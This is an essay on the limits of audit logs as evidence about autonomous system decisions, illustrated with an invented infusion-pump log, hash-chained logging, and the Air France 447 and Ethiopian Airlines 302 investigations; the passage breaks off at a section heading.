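# What Audit Logs Can and Cannot Establish About Decisions Made by Autonomous Systems

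## What a log records and what people ask of it

An audit log is a time-ordered record of a system's actions and events that an organisation keeps so others can examine it later. Banks log payments, hospitals log drug orders, and aircraft carry flight recorders. Software now steers cars, flags suspicious scans, sends emails on someone's behalf and makes many other decisions that people used to make. Such a system is autonomous if it chooses and carries out an action without a person confirming it first. When an autonomous system does harm, investigators usually ask for the log first.

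People tend to want more from a log than it can give. A log is good evidence that a machine did something at a certain second, but it doesn't establish whether the machine should have done it, or whether the manufacturer, the owner or the person on duty should pay. This is easy to forget because a precise entry, with a time, a version number and a reading, looks like a full account.

### What one entry holds

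Most log entries record the time, the actor, the action, the inputs, the software version and the result. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue of controls for US federal computer systems, has a similar requirement. Its rule on content, which Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces, says a record must establish what type of event occurred, when and where, its source, its outcome and the identity of whoever or whatever took part. Entries for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools such as email or a browser, need a few more fields. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the human who authorised the action, the data involved and their sensitivity, and the result of any check against policy.

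The log below is an invented example from an infusion pump, a bedside machine that feeds a drug into a vein. The drug raises blood pressure, and in automatic mode the pump's control software adjusts the dose by itself. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury and doses in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Line | Time | Actor | Action | Inputs | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
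| 1 | 22:47:10 | nurse-318 | turns on automatic mode | target pressure 65; highest dose 0.20 | 4.2 | accepted |
| 2 | 02:13:30 | controller | reads blood pressure | 54, from sensor A | 4.2 | valid |
| 3 | 02:14:00 | controller | raises dose from 0.08 to 0.12 | line 2; weight 70 kg | 4.2 | within limit |
| 4 | 02:14:01 | motor | speeds up from 8.4 to 12.6 ml per hour | line 3 | 1.9 | done |
| 5 | 02:19:20 | nurse-318 | silences high-pressure alarm | 97, from sensor A | 4.2 | alarm off |

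Before morning the patient has a stroke, and the family asks what happened at 02:14.

The control software writes four of these lines and a separate chip in the motor writes line 4, so most of the evidence about the controller comes from the controller itself. The manufacturer's engineers decided which events to log, as is normal practice. The federal catalogue, reprinted in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, has organisations choose the staff who select the event types to log. Real pumps keep similar records. The 2,044 pumps in *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors*, all at one large hospital in Riyadh, store every attempt to set a dose outside the hospital's range, every cancelled infusion and how staff dealt with each alert.

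The family, the hospital, the regulator and the manufacturer's insurer have seven questions between them.

1. Did it happen?
2. Is anything missing?
3. Who or what acted, and on whose authority?
4. What information did the system have?
5. What caused the action?
6. Was the action sound, and was it appropriate in context?
7. Who must answer for it?

### Did it happen, and is anything missing?

Line 3 is decent evidence that the software ordered a higher dose, and line 4 is decent evidence that the motor responded. The figures are consistent, since the dose and the flow both rise by half. Neither line shows that the drug reached the patient. A kinked tube would leave the same log, and somebody has to measure what is left in the syringe to rule that out.

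Measurements of real systems show a gap between an order and its execution. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether an AI agent's tool calls may run and records each decision before answering. Shaw crashed, froze and cut off parts of the service across 70 runs and 155,946 requests. The log held 287 decisions for which the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 that reached the client after its two-second deadline. Anyone who assumed that all of these recorded calls ran would have been wrong about an unknown number of them.

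The pump log may be missing a line. Line 5 records that an alarm was silenced, but no line records the alarm going off. The manufacturer may never log the start of an alarm, or the pump may have lost an entry. Researchers who work with real pumps meet the reverse problem, and *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* sets a rule for discarding alarm records that have a start but no end.

Financial auditors test separately for occurrence and completeness. As Zhao (2026) explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, occurrence means that the recorded events happened. Completeness means that the record holds every event of the relevant kind. Most of what vendors sell as tamper-proof logging protects a third property, integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them.

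### How a log can be intact and still incomplete

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets users add new lines at the end but not alter or delete old ones. This stops an ordinary user from tampering with the log but does little against an administrator who can replace the whole file.

A hash chain makes changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. In a chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it. Shaw's system uses this formula, with SHA-256 as the hash function:

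hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry number i in a fixed format, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and the two bars mean "joined end to end". The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀. For the pump, the software computes h₁ from h₀ and line 1, then h₂ from h₁ and line 2, and so on to h₅. Suppose someone later edits line 3 so the new dose reads 0.10. Line 3 no longer matches h₃. If the editor replaces h₃ as well, h₄ stops matching, because it was computed from the old h₃. A checker who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch.

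Anyone who controls the file can get round this by recomputing every fingerprint from line 3 onwards, which takes a fraction of a second. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening layer for AI agents in genetic design. A single administration controls both the system's log and the program that verifies it, so an insider could rewrite the chain from any point. The two usual defences are to lodge the latest fingerprint with an outsider, who will notice if the chain no longer leads to it, or to have the writer add a digital signature. The signature combines the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs by their protection against tampering, from zero (none) through append-only and hash-chained to signed. Only two of the approaches it surveys had any tamper-evident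 or cryptographic protection.

None of this restores a missing line. If someone cuts line 5 from the end of the pump log, lines 1 to 4 still form a valid chain, because removing the last entries from a valid chain leaves it valid. An outsider who holds the latest fingerprint and the number of entries can detect the deletion. But if the software never wrote a line for the start of the alarm, no fingerprint covered it, and the outsider's copy is missing it too. Signing the log only makes it more certain who wrote it.

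Shaw gives the example of an agent that refunds $450 just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. The chain still verifies after the restart because losing the latest entries only makes it shorter. Shaw then produced the same loss on purpose by setting the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk. Over five runs with crashes, seven decisions vanished after clients had received them, at least one in each run, and every chain passed verification. With the safer setting, which saves each entry before confirming it, no decisions vanished, and the 70 main runs lost none either. So engineers can do a lot to keep a log complete, at least against the 13 kinds of fault tested (all on one laptop, without a power cut). But Shaw could find the losses only because the client kept its own list of the decisions it had received.

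Such a client is a second writer, a party or device outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Without one, a claim that nothing is missing is often undecidable, meaning that the available records can neither support nor contradict it. Zhao proves this formally for a model of AI agents. The bedside monitor might serve as the pump's second writer if it stores its own alarms. An investigator would then check each alarm in either record against the other. Designers of logging tools do not always try to establish completeness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder with hash chains and outside anchoring, but lists completeness as a non-goal.

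### Who acted, on what information, and why

Line 3 lists the controller as the actor. Line 1 records nurse-318 as the person who switched it on and allowed it to go up to 0.20, so the change at 02:14 appears to have been within the controller's authority. But nurse-318 is an account, and a colleague may have used the badge. Whether a nurse may hand dosing over to software depends on the doctor's order and the hospital's rules, neither of which is in the log.

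The invented log also does not identify the patient, which is common in real logs. The logs in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* held no name, hospital number or other identifying detail. In a sample from a neonatal intensive care unit, *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* reports a valid patient number in 76% of pump records, a drug identifier in 89%, and both in only 68%. Logs can also fail to identify the pump. Some pumps go back to serial number 0 after a major repair, and if nobody re-enters the old number, several pumps look like one. An investigator may therefore need ward charts to establish that these five lines belong to this patient.

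The lines are better evidence of what information the system had. Line 2 gives a pressure of 54 from sensor A, marked valid, and line 3 refers back to it. The investigator still needs the design documents to learn what "valid" means. It might mean that the reading passed a check on the sensor's position, or only that it was a number between 0 and 300. Line 5 gives the reading on the pump when nurse-318 silenced the alarm, but it isn't evidence of whether the nurse looked at the reading or what the nurse took the alarm to mean. Someone has to ask the nurse, and the answer needs support from other evidence. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) points out that auditing standards treat inquiry as a weak form of evidence and call for inspection or a repeat of the procedure alongside it.

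The log alone can't establish cause, because a causal claim is about what would have happened otherwise, for instance with a reading of 64, and the log covers only what did happen that night. The low reading probably led to the higher dose, as the order of the lines suggests. Checking the dosing rule in the source code would help, as would rerunning the same software with a different reading. Both require the software that ran that night, and the label "4.2" may not be enough to identify it. Azarang surveyed 47 platforms that companies use to release software or to host AI models and agents. By default, none recorded a single fingerprint of the model version, instructions, tool definitions and settings that together shape an AI system's behaviour. Many recorded a version number, but that can stay the same when the thing it refers to changes.

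The log may also omit an earlier cause, such as a change in the height of the bed. Suppose that at 02:12 a porter lowered the bed but left sensor A on its stand, about 15 centimetres too high. A pressure sensor above the level of the heart reads low, in this case by about 11. The true pressure was then around 65, which is the target, so the patient needed no extra drug.

### A sound decision can end badly

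The bed example shows the difference between soundness and appropriateness in context, which people conflate when they ask whether the pump "got it right". A decision is sound if the information available at the time, the stakes and the applicable standard justified it, whatever the outcome. It is appropriate in context if it suited the actual situation, including facts that the system did not sense or record. Raising the dose was inappropriate because the sensor was too high, but the decision may still have been sound.

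Suppose 100 patients have pumps that show a pressure reading of 54. In 90 of them the pressure really is low, and in the other 10 the sensor is in the wrong place. Waiting harms 18 of the 90 and none of the 10. Raising the dose at once harms 3 of the 10 and none of the 90. Raising the dose is therefore the better policy, and for the 3 patients it harms, it is a good decision with a bad outcome. Waiting is the worse policy but would still end well for 82 of the 100 patients, so one good outcome is poor evidence of a good decision.

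Suppose the pump could have called a nurse to check the sensor first, and the delay would have harmed one patient in the 100. Raising the dose at once would then look hard to defend. The log doesn't record options that the designers left out, so an assessor has to find them in the design file. The assessor also needs a standard of care (what a competent professional would have done in the same position), which comes from clinical guidelines and expert witnesses. The probabilities have to come from many past cases, and they are only as good as their calibration, meaning how closely they match how often the predicted events happen.

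Azarang makes a similar distinction for software releases. Provenance covers where something came from, and traceability covers how things relate to each other. Justifiability covers whether the evidence available at the time supported taking the step, and only this check can end in a refusal. Even if a pump log had every field filled in and was fully traceable, the dose change could still have been unjustified.

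### Who must answer, and what they should have written down earlier

The log names one human account, nurse-318. The night's events also depended on the doctor who prescribed the drug, the engineers who wrote the dosing rule, and the managers who bought the pump and decided how many nurses would be on duty. Which of these people must answer for what happened depends on law, contracts and professional rules, and on who is asking. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a model in which accountability is a relationship between an actor, who gives an account, and a forum, which can question it and impose consequences. A court deciding on damages and a regulator deciding on a recall are different forums and need different records.

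There are two well-known arguments that those records have to start long before the decision. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes one of them from computer science. It argues that outsiders can't be sure from a published log how a system behaved unless they also have the source code, the inputs and the full operating environment. Testing the finished program doesn't solve this, because no amount of testing can cover everything the program might do. The paper concludes that designers must build for accountability from the start, so that a later reviewer can check whether the system applied one fixed rule to everybody, a property it calls procedural regularity.

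One of Kroll and colleagues' tools, the cryptographic commitment, works like a sealed envelope. Before selling the pump, the manufacturer computes a short code from the dosing software and publishes it. The code reveals nothing about the software. After an accident, the manufacturer gives a court the software and an opening key, and the court can verify that the software matches the published code. The label "4.2" can't establish that, although the court would still need proof that the pump was running the committed version. A dishonest manufacturer could also publish a code that it can never open, or destroy the key. The court would then know that something was wrong, but not what. Kroll and colleagues also make clear that a consistently applied rule can be a bad rule. If the rule was to trust sensor A whatever happened to the bed, the commitment would prove only that the manufacturer had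 chosen that rule in advance.

Cobbe and colleagues start from English administrative law. Courts that review a public body's decision mostly examine how it was made rather than whether the outcome was right. They check whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones and did not improperly delegate the decision. A judge can do much of this without knowing how a model works inside, but needs a record of people's choices. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to keep one at four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For the pump, that record would cover the reasons for buying an automatic mode, the risk assessment, the terms of the purchase, the choice of patients for testing, the training that night staff received and the findings of earlier audits. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that much of this goes unrecorded because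 nobody thinks of it as relevant, which they call unwitting opacity.

They insist that organisations record what actually happens, though not everything, since that would expose patients' private data and give reviewers too much to read. Written procedures aren't enough because daily practice comes to differ from them. For example, the hospital's manual may require a sensor check after every bed move, but the porters may never have heard of the rule.

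Their proposal is a framework that leaves open which records a given system would need. The case for it still seems strong, partly because, as Cobbe and colleagues warn, incomplete records that show a problem can suggest that the fault lies in the wrong place. If the inquiry into the stroke has the five lines and nothing from procurement, engineering or the ward manager, it will focus on nurse-318, the only person in the file.

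## Air France 447: a flight recording that did not show what the pilot saw

An airliner keeps a far fuller record than an infusion pump, and specialists spend months studying it after a crash. Air France flight 447 is a good test of how much such a record can explain. On 1 June 2009 the aircraft, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators eventually recovered almost everything its two flight recorders had stored. They understood the sequence of events within hours but needed another year to explain why a trained pilot had kept raising the nose of a stalling aircraft, and part of the explanation is still missing.

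### What the two recorders stored

The Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), the French agency for civil aviation accidents, investigated the crash. According to its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the A330 carried the two recorders that the rules require. The flight data recorder records values such as speed, altitude, control positions and warning states at fixed intervals. This one stored about 1,300 kinds of value and kept at least the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder had tracks for the pilots' microphones and another for a microphone that picks up the whole cockpit, and it kept the last two hours of sound. BEA aligned the two recordings to within about a tenth of a second by matching the warnings that appear in both.

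The recorders lay 3,900 metres underwater for 23 months. When BEA's engineers first downloaded the audio with the manufacturer's equipment, they got five files that were a few dozen seconds too short and didn't end with the crash. The equipment had used inconsistent markers for where the recording began and ended. The engineers then read each memory chip directly, worked out the right order and rebuilt the files. They noticed the gap because they knew how long the recording should be and that it had to end with the crash. People who check ordinary business logs rarely know how long a log should be or how it should end.

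Someone who doesn't know a recording's conventions can misread it, even if it is complete. The data recorder took its main airspeed figure from the left-hand display. If that figure became invalid, the recorder switched to the right-hand display without marking the change, so a careless reader could attribute a speed to the wrong display.

BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France* recounts that the aircraft transmitted 24 automatic maintenance messages to the ground in its last minutes. Four days after the crash, BEA correctly announced, based on these messages, that the measured speeds had disagreed with each other. But it misread one message, taking a fault report to mean that the crew had switched their displays to a different mode. The flight data later showed that they never had.

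### From lost airspeed to the sea

At about 2:02 universal time, the captain left the cockpit to rest. A co-pilot with 2,936 flying hours was at the controls in the right-hand seat. The co-pilot on the left had more than twice as many hours.

The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers rejected the conflicting readings and switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The pilot on the right said, "I have the controls." He moved his stick left because the aircraft was rolling to the right, but he also pulled it back.

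The nose rose to 11 degrees and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed. At 2:10:16 the other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds". Neither pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which would have given them a safe nose angle and thrust setting. The co-pilot on the left then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The nose came down a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

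A wing stalls when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep for it to produce enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The stall warning had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected. At 2:10:51 it came on again and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot on the right selected full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

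The captain returned at 2:11:42. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the angle of attack was above 40 degrees. The computers were designed to treat the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without a valid angle. About half a minute later the pilot pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake, although nothing he said confirms that he did. The recordings end at 2:14:28, with the nose still 16 degrees up and the aircraft falling at almost 11,000 feet per minute.

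The investigators had read out all the flight data by 14 May 2011 and the cockpit audio by the next day. BEA (2012) told a conference of air safety investigators that understanding what happened took "a matter of hours", but it was already clear that finding out why would require "more time than usual". The final report came out almost 14 months after the readout.

### The screen on the right

Much of the delay arose because the recorder did not store what appeared on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was pulling back on the sidestick. The rules required a recording only of the left-hand display.

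He also had a flight director, a pair of green bars in the middle of the display that indicate how to move the nose to follow a chosen path. The recorder stored whether the bars were visible, but not their position. So BEA knew that the bars were on the screen during the stall, but not whether they indicated raising or lowering the nose.

The investigators reconstructed the missing display in two steps, starting with the right-hand airspeed. They estimated it from the flight data, the maintenance messages, and fault reports stored in the guidance computers' memory. Those reports had no precise times, so the investigators had to match them with the two recorders. They established that the right-hand probe froze between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05, thawed temporarily at least once, and was permanently clear by 2:10:46. For the period in between, they drew up two histories, one with the longest freeze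 that fitted the evidence and one with the shortest. They could not tell which was more likely.

They then applied the guidance computer's rules to these speeds to calculate the highest and lowest possible positions of the horizontal bar. For some seconds, they could calculate only one limit. They used the recorded modes to identify the target that the bar was set to reach.

| Time | Guidance bars | Vertical target |
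|---|---|---|
| until 2:10:08 | visible | hold cruising altitude |
| 2:10:08 to 2:10:17 | gone | none |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | visible | return to cruising altitude |
| 2:10:21 to 2:10:26 | gone | none |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | visible | climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:36 to 2:10:42 | gone | none |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | visible | climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:43 to 2:10:47 | gone | none |
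| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | visible | climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

The last row covers nearly all of the 54-second stall warning. During that time the bar indicated a climb, and the pilot kept the nose close to it, on average slightly above. BEA thinks he was probably trying to follow it. The bars had disappeared and reappeared several times, which may have made them look more trustworthy, since a pilot would expect invalid guidance to stay off the screen. Crews following the unreliable-airspeed procedure switch the flight director off for this reason.

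This work explains only some of his nose-up inputs. The bars were gone between 2:10:08 and 2:10:17, while the first climb was developing, so he can't have been following them then. When they returned at 2:10:26, they first indicated that the nose should be lowered, and his inputs were consistent with that. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), from the aviation trade press, goes further, saying the bars prompted nose-up inputs every time they appeared, but BEA's own timeline doesn't support that. AIN also reports that BEA couldn't explain why he kept the nose up in the five seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the first stall warning.

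### Explanations that the recording could not settle

The BEA ruled out two simple explanations for the pilot's nose-up inputs. One was that he was sitting awkwardly and pulling the stick by accident, but the wreckage showed that his seat and armrest were set normally for someone of his build. The other was that moving the stick sideways also raised the nose, but the recording of the routine control check before take-off in Rio showed no such effect.

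Several explanations remained possible. He may have been concentrating on the roll or on the fault messages. He had wanted to climb before the failure and may have carried on with that plan, half consciously. The aircraft was near the top of a cloud layer, and clear sky may have attracted him. BEA also thinks he may have believed the aircraft was going too fast. The investigators again used a reconstructed instrument, this time an arrow that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead. It probably indicated acceleration around the time the long stall warning began. At about 2:11:42 he said "I have the impression we have speed", then cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. His words match his actions, so together they are fairly good evidence of what he believed at that moment, but much weaker evidence of what he believed a minute and a half earlier.

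Neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall warning. The recording proves that it sounded, but not that anyone noticed it. BEA cites experiments in which people under a heavy workload miss sounds, especially sounds that conflict with what they see. Another alert had also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. It is therefore plausible that the co-pilots didn't notice the warning, but no one can determine whether they did.

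BEA also found it hard to assess the captain's decision not to fly around the storms, because the weather radar picture was not recorded. It could not establish whether the crew had cleared any fault messages from the screen or how much they had slept in Rio.

BEA also tried to find out whether another crew would have done the same. In autumn 2011 it set up a group of three of its own investigators and four outside experts, two of them pilots, to study the human side of the accident. The investigators compared flight 447 with 17 similar cases of lost airspeed readings, using the crews' reports and statements. Those crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure either, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. BEA concluded that other crews could well have ignored the first, brief warning too.

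The comparison helps in judging soundness, which nobody can do from one flight alone. It shows that some of the failures were common among trained pilots, which is a reason to examine their training. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. But the 17 cases depend on what crews chose to report, and BEA says such reports are often imprecise. The comparison also doesn't make pulling back on the stick reasonable, and BEA still calls the inputs abrupt, excessive and unsuited to flight at that altitude.

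### The case for a camera

BEA recommended that the European and American regulators require recorders to store the position of the guidance bars and the flight information on the right-hand display. It also asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to require an image recorder with a view of the whole instrument panel. BEA remarked that investigators had made numerous similar recommendations over the previous ten years without any real progress.

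A camera would have saved the investigators much of their reconstruction. It would have recorded the flight director bars, the speed on the right-hand display and perhaps the radar picture, and it would have shown whether anyone tried to switch the autopilot back on. The extra data channels would supply some of this with less intrusion on privacy, but only for items chosen in advance, while a camera also records things that nobody expected to matter. Neither would show which instrument the pilot was looking at or how he interpreted it.

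Pilots' unions, among them the Air Line Pilots Association in North America, have long opposed cockpit cameras. They argue that the footage would leak and that employers or prosecutors would use it against crews. Flight 447 supports the first fear. In October 2011, while the investigation was still running, a book on pilot error printed part of the transcript of the voice recording, including personal conversations that had no bearing on the accident. BEA condemned the publication as a breach of European law, but the book was already on sale. When BEA recommended cockpit cameras, it also asked for very strict rules on who may view the images.

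ICAO has since required large aircraft to record what the cockpit screens display and how the crew operate the switches, but only for designs whose makers applied for certification from 2023 onwards. Older designs such as the A330 are exempt, so most airliners can fly for decades without such a recorder. For cameras that film the wider cockpit, ICAO's guidance allows the view to exclude the heads and shoulders of seated pilots. This partly addresses the privacy objection, but the recording then provides no evidence of where the pilots were looking.

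### An investigation that assigns no blame

The conflict over cameras is about how recordings are used afterwards, and aviation has unusual rules on that. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the only purpose of accident investigations is to prevent further accidents, and they do not apportion blame or liability. European law adds that a safety recommendation must never create a presumption of blame. Annex 13 also restricts the use of voice and image recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to investigations.

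People who expect punishment say less, and investigators need them to talk. Just culture applies the same idea to everyday reporting. Under the EU's definition, front-line staff don't face punishment for actions or decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but they do for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. These reports matter because a voice recorder that keeps only two hours will usually have overwritten a frightening episode by the time a long flight lands, so the crew's own account may be all that remains of what they thought and said. Better accounts of airspeed failures before Flight 447 might have revealed sooner that crews weren't using the procedure.

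France runs a judicial investigation alongside the separate safety investigation, and judicial experts watched BEA open the recorders. BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, told a Flight Safety Foundation forum that the public found the difference between the two hard to understand, and that many people had expected BEA to name the guilty. Even when an investigation doesn't assign blame, people can still disagree about what a recording means, as they did in the official dispute over Ethiopian Airlines 302.

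### The same recording before two courts

The criminal case against Air France and Airbus lasted far longer than the BEA's investigation. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but it later went to trial. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court found that the companies had made errors of "imprudence" but saw no indisputable causal link between those errors and the crash.

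The Paris Court of Appeal reheard the case in autumn 2025 and reversed the acquittal on 21 May 2026, convicting both companies and fining each the maximum of 225,000 euros. The court found them "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus points out that the judgment went against both the prosecutors' submissions and the earlier acquittal, and announces an appeal to the Court of Cassation, which will review the legal questions.

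The flight recording was the same in 2023 and in 2026, so it can't account for the change in verdict. The courts disagreed about fault and causation, including whether the passengers would have lived if Airbus and Air France had acted sooner on what they knew. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the appeal judges called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" because the companies could have dealt earlier with known risks, including icing of the probes and inadequate training.

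The evidence on such points is in maintenance files, training programmes and letters to regulators, and BEA's report contains some of it. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model of probe, and the first aircraft received the new one on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had reviewed the icing incidents and chosen not to make the change compulsory. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to keep early records of this sort.

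BEA lists the pilots' inputs among the events that led to the crash, while the appeal court's phrase "solely and entirely" leaves the pilots no share of responsibility. Both positions can be right, because BEA was explaining the sequence of events and the court was assigning liability. But anyone who reads only one of them will get a distorted idea of the accident.

The case also shows a limit of aviation's no-blame approach, which protects safety investigations and staff reports but was never meant to give companies immunity. A Paris court later convicted another airline, the Spanish carrier Swiftair, over a 2014 crash in the Sahel and gave it the same maximum fine on 28 September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026).

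### A black box for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), roboticist Alan Winfield and computer scientist Marina Jirotka propose that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously store what the robot senses and the relevant parts of its internal state. They argue that investigators will need such a record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without one.

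Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues later added a process for using it, in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). In their example, a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders, apparently aimlessly, without having called for help. The team proposed staging mock accidents like this one, with volunteers as the victim, the witnesses and the investigators. The investigators would have the robot's data and could also interview people.

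The interviews matter as much as the box. The box's data could establish whether the robot detected the fall and tried to raise the alarm, and might show that it had been moving towards her a second before. But if she fell because she misunderstood what the robot was about to do, the investigators would face the same problem as the BEA. They would need to know what the robot's screen, lights or voice had conveyed to her, and a box that stores only sensor readings and internal states might not record that.

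## Ethiopian Airlines 302: one flight recording, conflicting official conclusions

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi and crashed six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. It was the second crash of a nearly new 737 MAX in five months, after Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia, and regulators around the world soon grounded the type. Both flight recorders survived, and BEA, the French agency that had investigated Air France 447, downloaded their data at Ethiopia's request. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) led the investigation. The EAIB, BEA and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) worked from the same data but disagreed about what it meant.

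### What MCAS did

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at a steep angle of attack they produce extra lift that makes the nose easier to raise. Certification rules require that raising the nose take a harder pull on the controls as the aircraft nears a stall. MCAS was meant to restore that resistance by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

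The main input to MCAS was the angle of attack, measured by a small vane on the side of the nose. The aircraft had a vane on each side, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. It activated when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. It then turned the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.

Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could start again if the measured angle was still too high, and the software didn't limit how many times it could repeat. To stop it permanently, the crew had to flip two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. After that, they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

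### Six minutes of data

EAIB published the main recorded values in a preliminary report less than a month after the crash. Stabiliser positions are given in units, and a lower figure means the stabiliser pushes the nose further down.

| Time (UTC) | What the flight data recorder stored |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Angle from the left vane jumps and reaches 74.5 degrees; right vane stays near 15. Stall warning starts on the captain's side |
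| 05:38:50 | Status of the left vane's heater changes |
| 05:39:22 | Autopilot engages, then disconnects after 33 seconds |
| 05:40:00 | Automatic command moves stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | Pilot's trim switch moves it to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | Automatic command moves it to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Pilot's trim switch moves it to 2.3 |
| 05:40:41 | Third automatic command; stabiliser does not move |
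| 05:43:11 | Two short trim inputs by a pilot move it from 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | Automatic command moves it to 1.0 |

The engines stayed at take-off thrust throughout, and the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. After the last automatic command, the nose dropped to 40 degrees below the horizon. The aircraft hit the ground at about 05:44.

Even this basic account depends on some inference. At 05:40:35 the first officer said "stab trim cut-out" and the captain agreed. Six seconds later MCAS issued a command and the stabiliser didn't move, so the investigators concluded that the cutout switches were off. The first officer then tried the hand wheel and said that it wasn't working. At 05:43:11 the electric trim worked again, so somebody must have turned the switches back on. The pilots probably wanted the motor back because they couldn't turn the wheel against the force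 of the air at that speed. But the motor also let MCAS move the stabiliser again, which it did at 05:43:20.

### A bird or an electrical fault

The left vane's reading was wrong. An airliner climbing normally can't have an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, and the right vane gave a plausible figure. The agencies disagreed about why the left reading was wrong.

In its final report, published in December 2022, EAIB attributed the failure of the vane's heater and the sensor's false values to electrical problems that had existed since Boeing built the aircraft. Its evidence from the flight recording was the jump in the angle and the change in the heater's status. EAIB also relied on maintenance records of intermittent electrical and flight-control faults on earlier flights, and on the lack of any physical trace of a bird. According to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. safety experts dispute aspects of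 Ethiopia 737-MAX air crash findings*, the Ethiopian investigators noted that nobody had found a dead bird near the flight path.

The NTSB used the same two recorded values to conclude that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off. The heating element sits inside the vane, so losing the vane would also break the heater's circuit. The NTSB also compared the recording with data from earlier flights on which a bird was known to have hit a vane. It gave EAIB its evidence during the investigation, but EAIB left it out of the final report.

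The change in the heater's status is therefore consistent with both accounts. In one, the heater's failure helped cause the sensor's failure, and in the other, a blow caused both. The angle jumped six seconds before the heater's status changed, which slightly favours a blow. This timing isn't decisive, because a monitoring circuit can take a few seconds to react and the recorder samples each value only at intervals.

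Evidence from outside the flight recording helps more. The failure to find a bird is only weak evidence against a bird strike, since the search covered only part of the area and took place a week after the crash. Nobody recovered the sensor, Lincoln Daily News reports, so it could not be checked for damage. The maintenance records make an electrical fault more plausible, but they don't link any earlier fault to the sensor's behaviour on the day of the crash. Earlier bird strikes are better evidence because their cause is known and they left a similar pattern in the data. That evidence would be stronger if data from sensors that had failed electrically showed a different pattern.

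An impact seems the more likely explanation. BEA also begins its one-line summary of the accident with damage to an angle-of-attack probe. But without the vane, neither explanation is certain.

### What the crew did before MCAS activated

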